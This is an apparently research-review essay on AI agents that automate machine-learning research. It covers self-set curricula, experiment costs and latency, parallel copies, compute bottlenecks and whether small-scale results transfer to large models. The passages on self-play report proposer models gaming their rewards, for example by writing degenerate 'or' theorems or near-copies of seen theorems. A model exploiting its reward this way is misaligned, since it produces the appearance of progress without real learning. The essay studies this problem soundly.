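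To set target scores for the agent, the system ran several standard methods on the new data. It discarded the task if a supposedly harder target came out below an easier one. The process yielded 848 training tasks and cut the average running time of a solution from 196 seconds to 14.

After reinforcement learning on these tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model won medals in six of 22 unseen Kaggle competitions, up from three before training. A version trained instead to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to the original 60 tasks won medals in five. The gain also depended on the software that managed the search. With AIDE, the trained model won no more medals than the untrained one. Formatting and a valid submission could earn 0.4 of the maximum reward of 1, so some of the improvement probably comes from more reliable engineering.

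In both projects, the tasks were fixed before training began, so the agent being trained had no influence over them. They were presumed worthwhile because they came from the Kaggle competitions or from GPT-5's account of what researchers study. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) instead uses 30 test tasks that a language model wrote from job advertisements in finance, robotics and pharmaceuticals.

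### Does a self-made curriculum stay useful?

Supporters of open-ended generation argue that a proposer can keep supplying harder problems as the solver improves, while any fixed collection eventually runs out. The evidence is strongest where a program can check the answers reliably. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) reports that a model improved steadily as it generated more problems in the programming language Rust and wrote solutions that a formal verifier could prove correct. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent planted bugs in real software and learned to repair them. It outperformed both an agent trained on human-written descriptions of software problems and a version of itself that practised only on bugs from earlier rounds. The second comparison shows that new problems had some value beyond extra practice.

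Critics expect agents that set their own tasks to drift towards ones that are easy to generate and check. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this happen in longer training runs. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For each unproved theorem, a second copy of the model wrote a simpler, related theorem for the first to practise on.

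When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, it learned to write long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with under 10% of the original set. The solver could prove more of these practice theorems, but it made less progress on the ones that mattered.

Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model as a guide, which scored each practice theorem for clarity and relevance to its target. The guide raised the projected final success rate from 65.5% to 67.1%. Without either the guide or the unproved theorems in the proposer's prompt, self-set practice gave no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. The complete system eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each, though the smaller model had far more attempts. The proposer therefore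 kept producing useful practice, but it depended on targets from outside and on the taste of the researchers, who wrote the guide's instructions after inspecting the generated theorems for flaws.

Rewarding learning progress doesn't remove the problem. In a Lean experiment in *CompassPlay*, the proposer could see the theorem that defined its reward. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies of the ones it had seen, and many differed only in their variable names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

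Novelty is hard to measure. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes self-set problems that look different but exercise the same reasoning skills. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that this lack of variety begins early in training and that standard measures of varied wording don't detect it. Zhao and colleagues saw a simple form of the problem when they asked their proposer to build new programs from old ones. The new programs often just returned the old programs' results, which made the puzzles no harder.

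The risk is greater when nothing outside the model checks the answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, describes collapse as the default outcome if the system fails to filter its training data or to tie its rewards to reality. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) adds that checking the proposer against real results can speed up the collapse if the solver's reward has no such check. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey, proposers in open-ended domains favour tidy, familiar tasks and have no success rate to judge difficulty by. Some researchers are trying to extend the method anyway. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) describes self-directed training for agents that write long research reports. An earlier system could use only short questions with easily checked answers.

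Another objection is that a model judging interestingness only gives human opinion back to the agent, which again raises Silver and Sutton's concern about human prejudgement. *OMNI* accepts this premise, since it aims to reproduce human judgment. Models' weak results on *TASTE* and *rTaste* also give reason to doubt their judgment of untested research ideas.

Bailey and colleagues' guide shows that borrowed judgment can still be useful, although the guide never learned from the results. They expect harder problems to require a guide that does, for instance by learning which practice problems soon led to a proof of the target. Such a guide would learn from experience what is worthwhile, but people would still choose the targets.

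### Better exercises or better research questions?

Almost all these studies measure how well a model solves problems, and a few also isolate the effect of a better proposer. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training their proposer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write, and the system proved fewer target theorems than it did with a trained proposer. *SWE-growth* (2026) gives an example from software, where a student model learns partly from a stronger teacher. The student repaired one bug from a trained bug-writer in two of four attempts, and the teacher repaired it in all four. With the untrained bug-writer, the teacher succeeded in only one of four attempts, so the student had little to learn from the teacher.

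These proposers learned to choose better exercises, which is different from choosing better research questions. An exercise is valuable for its effect on the solver. Nobody needs to know what a puzzle program outputs, and the puzzle has no further use once the solver has mastered that kind of task. The answer to a research question may be worth having even if the agent learns nothing else from finding it. The learnability reward does not measure that value. It is zero for an important open problem if all eight attempts fail, and 0.5 for a trivial puzzle that the solver gets right half the time.

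To show that training helps a model choose better research problems, researchers would need to give a trained and an untrained proposer the same literature and budget, then have the same agent investigate the problems each one chose. They could then compare how useful the answers were for later work. *rTaste* had agents attempt every experiment its models proposed, but it didn't compare models before and after this kind of training. Cai and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues compared trained and untrained agents, but those agents never chose a problem in training or in the tests.

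## How fast does experience accumulate, and do more copies speed it up?

An agent gains experience only as fast as its experiments finish. In a year, it could learn from about 105,000 five-minute experiments run one after another, but from only about 36 ten-day ones. More copies of the agent can run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten the wait for any one result, so they help least when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

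### What a record costs

Reinforcement learning on real results is expensive because every proposal needs its own training run. In Lin and colleagues' example, 100 updates require 25,600 runs, each taking about 45 GPU-hours on B200s, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip. At $14.21 per GPU-hour, each run costs $639 and all 25,600 cost $16.4 million.

LM2LM used 200 real runs instead, and generating its data cost $40,050. Its training scored about 24,600 proposals, which would have cost about $4.8 million to run at the 14 GPU-hours its own runs averaged, so the saving is about 120-fold. Comparing with the earlier figure gives a 400-fold saving, but that figure assumes 45 GPU-hours per run for a model with 486 million parameters, and LM2LM's runs mostly used smaller models.

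Real runs accounted for almost all of the $40,050. The world model's predictions cost about $860 in total, or three to four cents per proposal, compared with $196 for an average run. Training the proposer added $16,100. These figures leave out the cost of using the models that wrote the proposals and the code.

The price of a record depends mostly on the size of the experiment. The table uses Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour for an H100 and Lin and colleagues' price for a B200, a faster chip. AI companies rarely publish the cost of their largest runs, so the last row is an invented example.

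| Experiment | GPU-hours | Cost | Possible rounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute run on one H100 | 0.08 | $0.21 | 105,000 |
| One experiment in TasteVal | 1.7 | $12 | 4,400 |
| Complete TasteVal run | 40 | $282 | 180 |
| Average LM2LM training run | 14 | $196 | 5,200 |
| Ten days on 10,000 B200s | 2.4 million | $34 million | 36 |

The TasteVal costs are for Opus 5.5 and include language-model fees, which make up about two-thirds of the total. A complete run costs more than a single experiment, but it shows whether a whole approach to a problem worked. An agent needs records of complete runs to learn when to abandon an approach, and it can collect far fewer of these than records of single experiments.

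Reading more records doesn't always improve a model's choices. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol different numbers of records to read before it proposed changes to autoregressive models. Its average gain was 6.51 thousandths of a bit per byte without any records, but fell to −1.99 with 100 records, which cost $19,839 to produce. The average was −0.70 with 200 records and recovered to 6.15 only with 300, which cost $60,001. The weaker Qwen3.8-27B benefited from reading all 300, but the first 100 made almost no difference. A small collection may mislead a model that already has good general knowledge, though the experiment doesn't establish why the gains fell.

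### How many rounds fit into a year

Serial latency includes more than the experiment itself. The agent also has to choose the experiment, write the code and interpret the result. If these times are in hours, the number of rounds in a year is

*R* = 8,760 / (*t*_decide + *t*_build + *t*_run).

With *k* copies working at once, the total number of experiments rises to *kR*, but *R* stays the same.

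The time between experiments matters most when the experiments are short. In TasteVal, the median model run took 48 hours to use 40 hours of GPU time. Spread over two dozen experiments, the other eight hours come to about 20 minutes each. If a five-minute experiment also needed 20 minutes of thinking and coding, an agent would complete about 21,000 rounds a year instead of 105,000. A faster language model would then help more than a faster training run. The extra 20 minutes would hardly matter for a ten-day experiment.

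Lin and colleagues' $16 million example would be expensive but not necessarily slow. Their own runs used about eight GPUs each, and at that size a 45-GPU-hour run takes about 5.6 hours. With 2,048 GPUs, all 256 proposals for an update could run at the same time, and 100 updates would take 23 days. The same experiments would take more than 16 years on eight GPUs.

Buying more than 2,048 GPUs would not shorten the 23 days unless each training run could use more of them efficiently, because the proposer has to learn from one set of results before it makes the next proposals. If every experiment took ten days, the 100 updates would take 1,000 days, no matter how many copies were working.

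### What more copies add

More copies let an agent try more ideas in each round, but with diminishing returns. If the gains from proposed changes follow a bell curve, the best of ten proposals will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above it. Each tenfold increase in proposals adds less than the one before. Copies can also repeat a promising experiment with different random seeds, which helps separate a small improvement from noise without using another round.

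Copies can also pool their records. If a thousand agents each completed a TasteVal run, they would produce about 24,000 records in roughly two days, and every agent could search them all. But copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, as some of the proposals in Kanke's *rTaste* showed. A shared list of planned experiments would prevent exact duplicates, but a thousand copies might still explore far fewer than a thousand different directions.

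Training goes further by storing all the copies' lessons in shared weights. LM2LM collected 2,048 proposals at a time from 256 research situations and used their scores for eight updates to a single proposer. Every later copy of that proposer benefits from all the scores without reading them. People in a laboratory can share notes, but they can't combine their learning this way.

Shared experience could be especially useful when methods change. Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out in an essay on data bottlenecks that models understand today's methods partly because people have written so much about them. A technique invented by AI systems would have no such literature, so they might use it less skilfully than the one it replaced. Many copies using the technique in different settings could create the missing examples, though this would take time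 and compute.

In some searches, copies can also reduce the number of rounds. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program made its training runs fail. A single agent can test the version halfway through the sequence, discard half the candidates and repeat, finding the fault in ten rounds of one experiment each. Thirty-one copies can test 31 evenly spaced versions at once, which narrows the fault to one of 32 parts, and then divide that part the same way. They need two rounds but run 62 experiments, while 1,023 copies could test every candidate in one round.

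This works because the agent can list every useful test in advance, which is often impossible in research. If an experiment unexpectedly links a training failure to a few damaged data files, the next step is to find out what is wrong with them. Nobody would have planned that test before seeing the result, so even a thousand copies could not have run it in the first round.

Running more experiments doesn't guarantee that an agent learns more from them. GPT-4 had a compute multiplier of only 0.03, even though it proposed 85 experiments per TasteVal run, compared with 24 for Opus 5.5. When Opus 4.8 did its own coding, it did about three times as many training runs as when it worked through the separate Coder, but it scored its work about half as often, and its compute multiplier hardly changed.

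TasteVal does not test parallel copies, but Jaffe and Sherburn think models are probably improving faster at using parallel compute than serial compute. If so, their doubling time of 3.0 months understates the pace of improvement for companies with large clusters.

### Trading extra experiments for fewer rounds

Neural-network training offers a way to think about this trade-off. Training proceeds in steps, and each step uses a batch of examples to estimate how the weights should change. Larger batches give more accurate estimates and so reduce the number of steps, until the estimate is so accurate that extra examples add little. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, published in 2018, McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues described the relationship as

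(*S*/*S*_min − 1)(*E*/*E*_min − 1) = 1.

Here *S* is the number of steps needed to reach a given performance, and *E* is the total number of examples. *S*_min is the smallest possible number of steps, however large the batches. *E*_min is the smallest possible number of examples, however many steps the training takes.

By analogy, a step corresponds to a round of research and an example to an experiment. A hypothetical project needs at least 10 rounds and at least 200 experiments. If it takes 20 rounds, *S*/*S*_min is 2, so the first bracket equals 1. The second bracket must also equal 1, so the project needs 400 experiments, or 20 per round. The table adds two other points on the same curve and assumes each round takes ten days.

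| Rounds | Total experiments | Experiments per round | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 220 | 2 | 3 years |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 200 days |
| 11 | 2,200 | 200 | 110 days |

Running 20 experiments per round instead of 2 saves more than two years and requires less than twice as many experiments in total. Running 200 per round instead of 20 saves only another 90 days and requires 5.5 times as many in total. The project takes at least 100 days no matter how many copies are used.

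The formula describes how averaging many noisy measurements of the same thing makes the answer clearer. Experiments often test different things, so averaging their results may make no sense. Nobody has shown that research follows this curve, and it is hard to know in advance the minimum number of rounds a real project needs. The analogy mainly illustrates why extra copies can help a lot at first but hardly at all later.

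Results on bandit problems are more encouraging. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Regret is the total payoff lost by not choosing the best option every time. In the batched version, the person must commit to each batch of choices before seeing any of its results. A simple strategy is to try every option in the first batch, drop those that are clearly worse, and use later batches to compare the rest more precisely.

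*Batched Bandit Problems*, published in 2016 by Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, showed that very few batches are enough when there are two options. Gao, Han and colleagues extended the result to larger numbers of options in 2019, in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*. For *T* trials divided into *M* well-chosen batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

*T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − *M*))).

With 10,000 trials, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this gives about 464 for two batches, 193 for three and 136 for four. Seeing every result before making the next choice would give about 100. Four rounds of feedback therefore give most of the benefit of 10,000. The number of batches needed to stay close to the best possible rate grows extremely slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*.

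Research differs from the bandit problem because the list of options isn't fixed. An experiment can lead to an idea nobody had considered, or show that the original question was mistaken. Bandit theory also assumes that an option's average payoff stays the same, but the value of a change to a training recipe depends on what other changes are already in it. An agent that had to plan all its work in four batches could choose well among its initial ideas but would have few chances to develop new ones.

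Some research tasks resemble bandit problems. LM2LM's proposer chose mainly from a library of possible changes, and it received real results in only four batches, one of 100 runs before training and three of 31, 38 and 31 runs during it. Its average gain on autoregressive tasks was 1.81 before the first correction, 10.85 just before the second and 18.01 just before the third, then changed little. The proposer also had more training at each point, so the new results don't account for the whole rise. Even so, a few rounds of real feedback were enough to train a proposer that beat GPT-6 Sol on average.

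### Can more research labour replace compute?

If copies of an AI researcher became very cheap, companies might have far more of them than their computers could keep supplied with experiments. Researchers disagree about how severely this would limit progress. The argument usually starts from a standard economic formula, in which *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the pace of progress:

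*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

The number *α* sets the relative weight of the two inputs, and *ρ* describes how easily one can replace the other. If *ρ* is below zero and compute stays fixed, progress has a ceiling even with unlimited labour. The table shows how much progress speeds up when *α* is 0.5 and compute stays fixed.

| *ρ* | Speed-up with 100 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
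|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an argument by Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. If the same value applied to AI research, even unlimited AI labour could make progress only about six times faster. But a factory is a poor model for an AI laboratory, and evidence from AI companies would be more relevant.

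That evidence is contradictory. The usual method is to measure how companies respond when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should buy much more compute per employee. The size of the response gives the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). A value above 1 means one input can readily replace the other, while a value below 1 means a shortage of either holds back progress.

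Data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 give an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58 when the input is raw compute. The estimate is −0.10 when the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the margin of error easily includes zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. The estimates differ because compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that experiments near their size became more expensive.

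The estimate based on large experiments is probably the better of the two. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer so much. But the estimate depends on very rough data. It assumes that every company always spent the same proportion of its training compute on research, a ratio taken from one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. The data also cover only four companies, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research.

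Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker limit than manufacturing data imply. Those data come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. In a survey for another project, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every employee were as good as the best one, and their median guess was a factor of six.

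More efficient algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute as before, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at that level. Companies may still need experiments close to the size of their largest models, and efficiency gains don't help if those models keep growing. Forethought replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. It argues that progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential.

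That is a good argument against a strict limit, though larger research staffs and cheaper small experiments may have hidden a weaker limit. Forethought puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, which would let abundant labour speed up research considerably before the limit mattered. Its essay on data bottlenecks concedes that some improvements work better at larger scale, and that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether experiments on small models can replace those on large ones.

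The formula also leaves out serial latency. It treats 1,000 GPU-hours as the same input whether a company uses 1,000 GPUs for an hour or one GPU for six weeks. A lab could have plenty of compute and still have to wait for results, or have little and learn quickly from small experiments.

### Getting more from each round

Stopping unpromising experiments early saves time and compute. Suppose an agent runs ten-day experiments one after another and can stop half of them after two days. The average experiment then takes six days, and the agent completes about 61 a year instead of 36. But it risks discarding changes that start badly and do well later.

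Current models cancel few of their experiments. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 cancelled about 1.6 of its 24 experiments per run, and GPT-6 Astra cancelled an experiment in only about one run in seven. The human experts cancelled 5.4 of their 49. Testing one change at a time gave the experts more opportunities to stop a bad idea without losing other results.

Smaller runs save even more time, but only if their results hold for larger models. Predicting a result avoids the run altogether, though predictions need regular correction from real results. LM2LM's predictions took 4.3 hours in total, while its 200 real experiments would have taken 339 hours if run one after another.

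Models are improving only slowly at predicting experimental results, even when they can read earlier results from the same run. If the trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's forecasting test continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap between a naive forecast and the best achievable one by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. An agent could then skip many routine experiments and save its compute for those with uncertain outcomes. But experiments with surprising results are often the most useful, and an agent that trusted its forecasts too much might never run them.

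Agents can also keep thinking while their experiments run. The TasteVal variant that had Opus 5.0 do this appeared to be 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. It searched the literature much more widely and cancelled more experiments (3.4 per run, compared with 1.25).

Even if the improvement is real, it equals only about 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate, and it raised the total cost by 53%. The variant cost 42% more than the newer Opus 5.5, and their results were statistically indistinguishable, so switching to Opus 5.5 was better value on these tasks.

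Extra thinking is a large expense in a TasteVal run because one GPU is cheap and language-model fees make up most of the cost. Before a $34 million experiment, thousands of dollars' worth of extra thinking would add almost nothing to the total. It would pay for itself if it occasionally prevented a badly designed run, and the agent could do much of it during the ten-day wait for the previous result.

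## Do lessons from small, cheap experiments hold at frontier scale?

Small experiments usually show which changes will help a model several times larger, but they predict less reliably how much each change will help. Some changes that improve small models harm large ones. This matters for research agents because nearly all their experience comes from proxy scale, meaning small models or short training runs used in place of full-size ones. LM2LM's proposer learned from models with at most 486 million parameters, while developers have trained models with about a trillion.

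### When two scaling curves cross

As models grow, the gain from a change can persist, shrink or reverse. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, formulas fitted to a series of training runs. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. *A* sets how far the loss starts above *E*, and *α* sets how quickly that excess falls.

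Suppose a standard recipe has *E* = 2, *A* = 1 and *α* = 0.10. A new optimizer and a new attention mechanism each lower *A* to 0.9. The optimizer doesn't change *α*, but the attention mechanism lowers it to 0.08. The speed-up from each change is the compute the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute used with the change.

| Compute | Standard loss | Loss with new optimizer | Loss with new attention | Optimizer speed-up | Attention speed-up |
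|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.900 | 2.900 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.568 | 2.623 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.398 | 2.358 | 2.431 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.251 | 2.226 | 2.298 | 2.9 | 0.18 |

At one unit of compute, the two changes are indistinguishable. The attention mechanism's curve crosses the standard recipe's at about 194 units, and beyond that the mechanism makes the model worse. At a million units, the standard recipe would match the mechanism's loss with 18% of the compute.

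The optimizer's speed-up stays the same while its reduction in loss falls from 0.100 to 0.025, so comparing losses alone can make a lasting gain look as if it is fading. A gain can also shrink without reversing, if the speed-up falls towards 1 without dropping below it.

### The dispute over optimizers

Optimizers are the best-studied case of gains that shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, the long-standing default, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured each alternative's speed-up by estimating how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. If an alternative used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

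Developers of several of these optimizers had claimed twofold speed-ups over AdamW, but many of those claims relied on a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made AdamW up to twice as fast in one widely copied recipe. After Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned every optimizer, the best was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. They did not train a model as large as 7 billion parameters, but their fitted curves predict that Muon, the optimizer in the earlier Nanochat example, would do slightly worse than AdamW at that size.

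The ranking of optimizers also depended on the length of training. Muon did best with ordinary amounts of data, but two other optimizers overtook it when the models trained on eight times as much. Loss curves sometimes crossed during training, which makes it riskier to stop experiments early.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that badly scaled settings caused the decline. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that slightly shrinks the weights at each step) to suit each model's size, Muon and two related optimizers kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these adjustments, the speed-up quickly disappeared. Small tuning errors matter because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can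 correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

Wen, Hall and colleagues had also adjusted their settings for model size. They confirmed that the predicted settings were close to the best for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but an error in Muon's settings could still have hidden part of its advantage. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), makes this more plausible. It again found a speed-up of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20% to 30% for a version that fixed the overall size of the weights and of each update. At 8 billion parameters, that version finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

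Muon has also worked on much larger models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that its advantage over AdamW held from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters when the two were compared at equal training steps. But each Muon step took longer, and AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner in wall-clock time. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the developers of Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon. This shows that Muon works at that scale, but not how much faster it is than a well-tuned AdamW.

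A poorly tuned baseline can also hide a gain that grows with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon that changes its weight decay. Comparisons with poorly tuned ordinary Muon overstated the variant's benefit about tenfold. The benefit that remained after proper tuning grew with model size, but this trend rests on three sizes, the largest with only 94 million parameters.

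### Where past efficiency gains came from

Small experiments may also underrate the most important improvements. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train language models by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find the changes responsible by removing modern components from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and together the components accounted for less than a factor of ten.

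Replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer saved much more compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of 77.

Dividing compute differently between model size and training data produced another gain that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement in total. The two scale-dependent changes together contributed a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the gains multiply.

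The 88% figure is uncertain because it extends trends from models with at most 29 million parameters to far larger ones. It also assumes that developers followed one rule for dividing their compute and then switched to another. Ho and colleagues had found little sign in historical data that new algorithms changed the exponents of scaling laws. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are good evidence that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale, but weaker evidence about how much of all progress came from advances whose benefits grow with scale.

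Experiments on small models gave a misleading lesson about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as compute increased, model size should grow much faster than the amount of data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the error partly to the earlier study's use of small models and the way it counted their parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who followed the earlier advice trained large models on too little data.

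### Architecture changes

A finding can fail to carry over even at the same scale. Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in a shared codebase and found that most brought no improvement (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). The original gains may have depended on details of the software or task used in the first tests.

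Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the test with 19 newer changes. At 1.2 billion parameters, six appeared to help, but only two of the gains remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. One of the two moved some of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. At 3 billion parameters, training with this change broke down in all three attempts.

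Nine other changes completed training at the larger size, and all nine had effects in the same direction as at the smaller size. But the order of the seven promising ones changed, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes. The differences among these seven were small and may have been mostly noise. Experiments on the smaller models could distinguish helpful changes from very harmful ones, but could not identify the best of the helpful ones. Zhao, Lu and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change, so they may have underrated some.

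They also found that a model can get much worse with little change in validation loss. One change to the attention mechanism raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on a set of benchmarks by 16 percentage points. A reward based only on loss would barely penalize an agent for this change.

### Rankings of training data

Small models have been more reliable for choosing training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of collections, they tested whether small models could predict which one would produce the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. Rankings from 150-million-parameter models were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these smaller runs used about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

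An error rate of one in five is acceptable for screening ideas cheaply, but a developer would want a further test before an expensive run. The larger model was only about seven times the size of the smaller one, so the result is weak evidence for what would happen with a thousandfold increase.

Better measurements and training settings can make small experiments more informative, so part of research judgment is knowing how to design them. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the probability they gave to the right answer, instead of whether they got it right, several benchmarks became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that when small models were trained at standard learning rates, their rankings of data collections correlated only moderately (below 0.75) with those of larger models. Very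 low learning rates, which nobody would use to train a finished model, made the rankings more reliable.

### Keeping the best learning rate in place

Maximal-update parametrization, or μP, removes one common reason why results from small models don't hold for large ones. The best learning rate usually changes with a model's width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) presents μP as a way to tune a small model and use nearly the same settings on a large one without tuning again.

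In a wider layer, each output is a sum over more inputs. Adam, which AdamW is based on, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out. If each input is about 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step changes an output by about 1.28 in a layer of width 128. In a layer of width 4,096, the same learning rate changes it by about 41, which could make training unstable.

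μP divides the learning rate of these layers by the increase in width. Width 4,096 is 32 times as large as 128, so the rate falls to about 0.0003 and the output again changes by 1.28. The method also rescales the random starting weights, which shrink with the square root of the width in the middle layers and with the width itself in the final layer. A given base learning rate then has about the same effect on each layer at every width, so the best value stays in about the same place.

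The exact rule depends on the optimizer. Muon, for example, controls the size of its updates, so the learning rate for the middle layers can stay the same as those layers widen. The theory behind μP describes extremely wide networks, but Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate still drifted for some optimizers at realistic widths. They recommend further checks when the width changes by more than a factor of ten.

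μP transfers settings, which is different from transferring findings. It helps an agent compare two methods fairly at a larger size, but a well-tuned method can still lose its advantage as the model grows.

### Improvements found by agents

Some changes found by research agents have carried over to larger models. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post, describes a two-day run of Karpathy's autoresearch on a 12-layer version of Nanochat. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20 that lowered the validation loss. Together, these changes cut the time a 24-layer version took to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. Karpathy wrote in a Hacker News comment that a second round had reduced the time to 1.65 hours, partly through changes to the architecture.

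The improvements transferred as a group, but these results don't show how many of the 20 would have helped the larger model individually. The nanochat project is also well suited to this kind of transfer, because a single depth setting determines the model's size and adjusts the other settings to match, and the project accepts only changes that work at every depth. Even the larger model trains in under two hours, so the test covers only a small part of the gap between small experiments and frontier scale.

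Another way to test transfer is to train for longer. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) does this with programs that agents found using ten-minute training runs. One program reached a given loss after 30 minutes, while the reference program needed about 45.8 minutes. Such advantages lasted for four to five times the length of the original runs but not indefinitely, partly because some programs contained training schedules suited to short runs.

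An agent can also fail to notice that its old lessons no longer apply. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first worked on an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters. Switching off Mixup, a technique that blends training images, improved accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. When the agent moved to a 22-million-parameter model, it kept its old settings until a person prompted it to check them. On this model, switching Mixup on improved accuracy by 0.77 points. The new task also had 100 image categories instead of 10, so the reversal may have had little to do with model size.

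### What a proposer learns at proxy scale

A proposer rewarded for results on small models learns what works on small models. In the scaling example, the optimizer and the attention mechanism both give a gain of 0.100 at one unit of compute, so training would raise the probability of proposing each by the same amount. If the attention mechanism's gain were slightly higher at that size, the proposer would learn to prefer it, even though it harms large models.

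The opposite error is to undervalue changes that help more as models grow. The transformer was already far better than the LSTM in small experiments, so an agent running them would have chosen the transformer but underestimated its benefit by a factor of about ten. But a change that helps only above proxy scale would earn a negative reward, and the proposer would learn to avoid it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this problem with an extreme model. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute, an AI system's capability is

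min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

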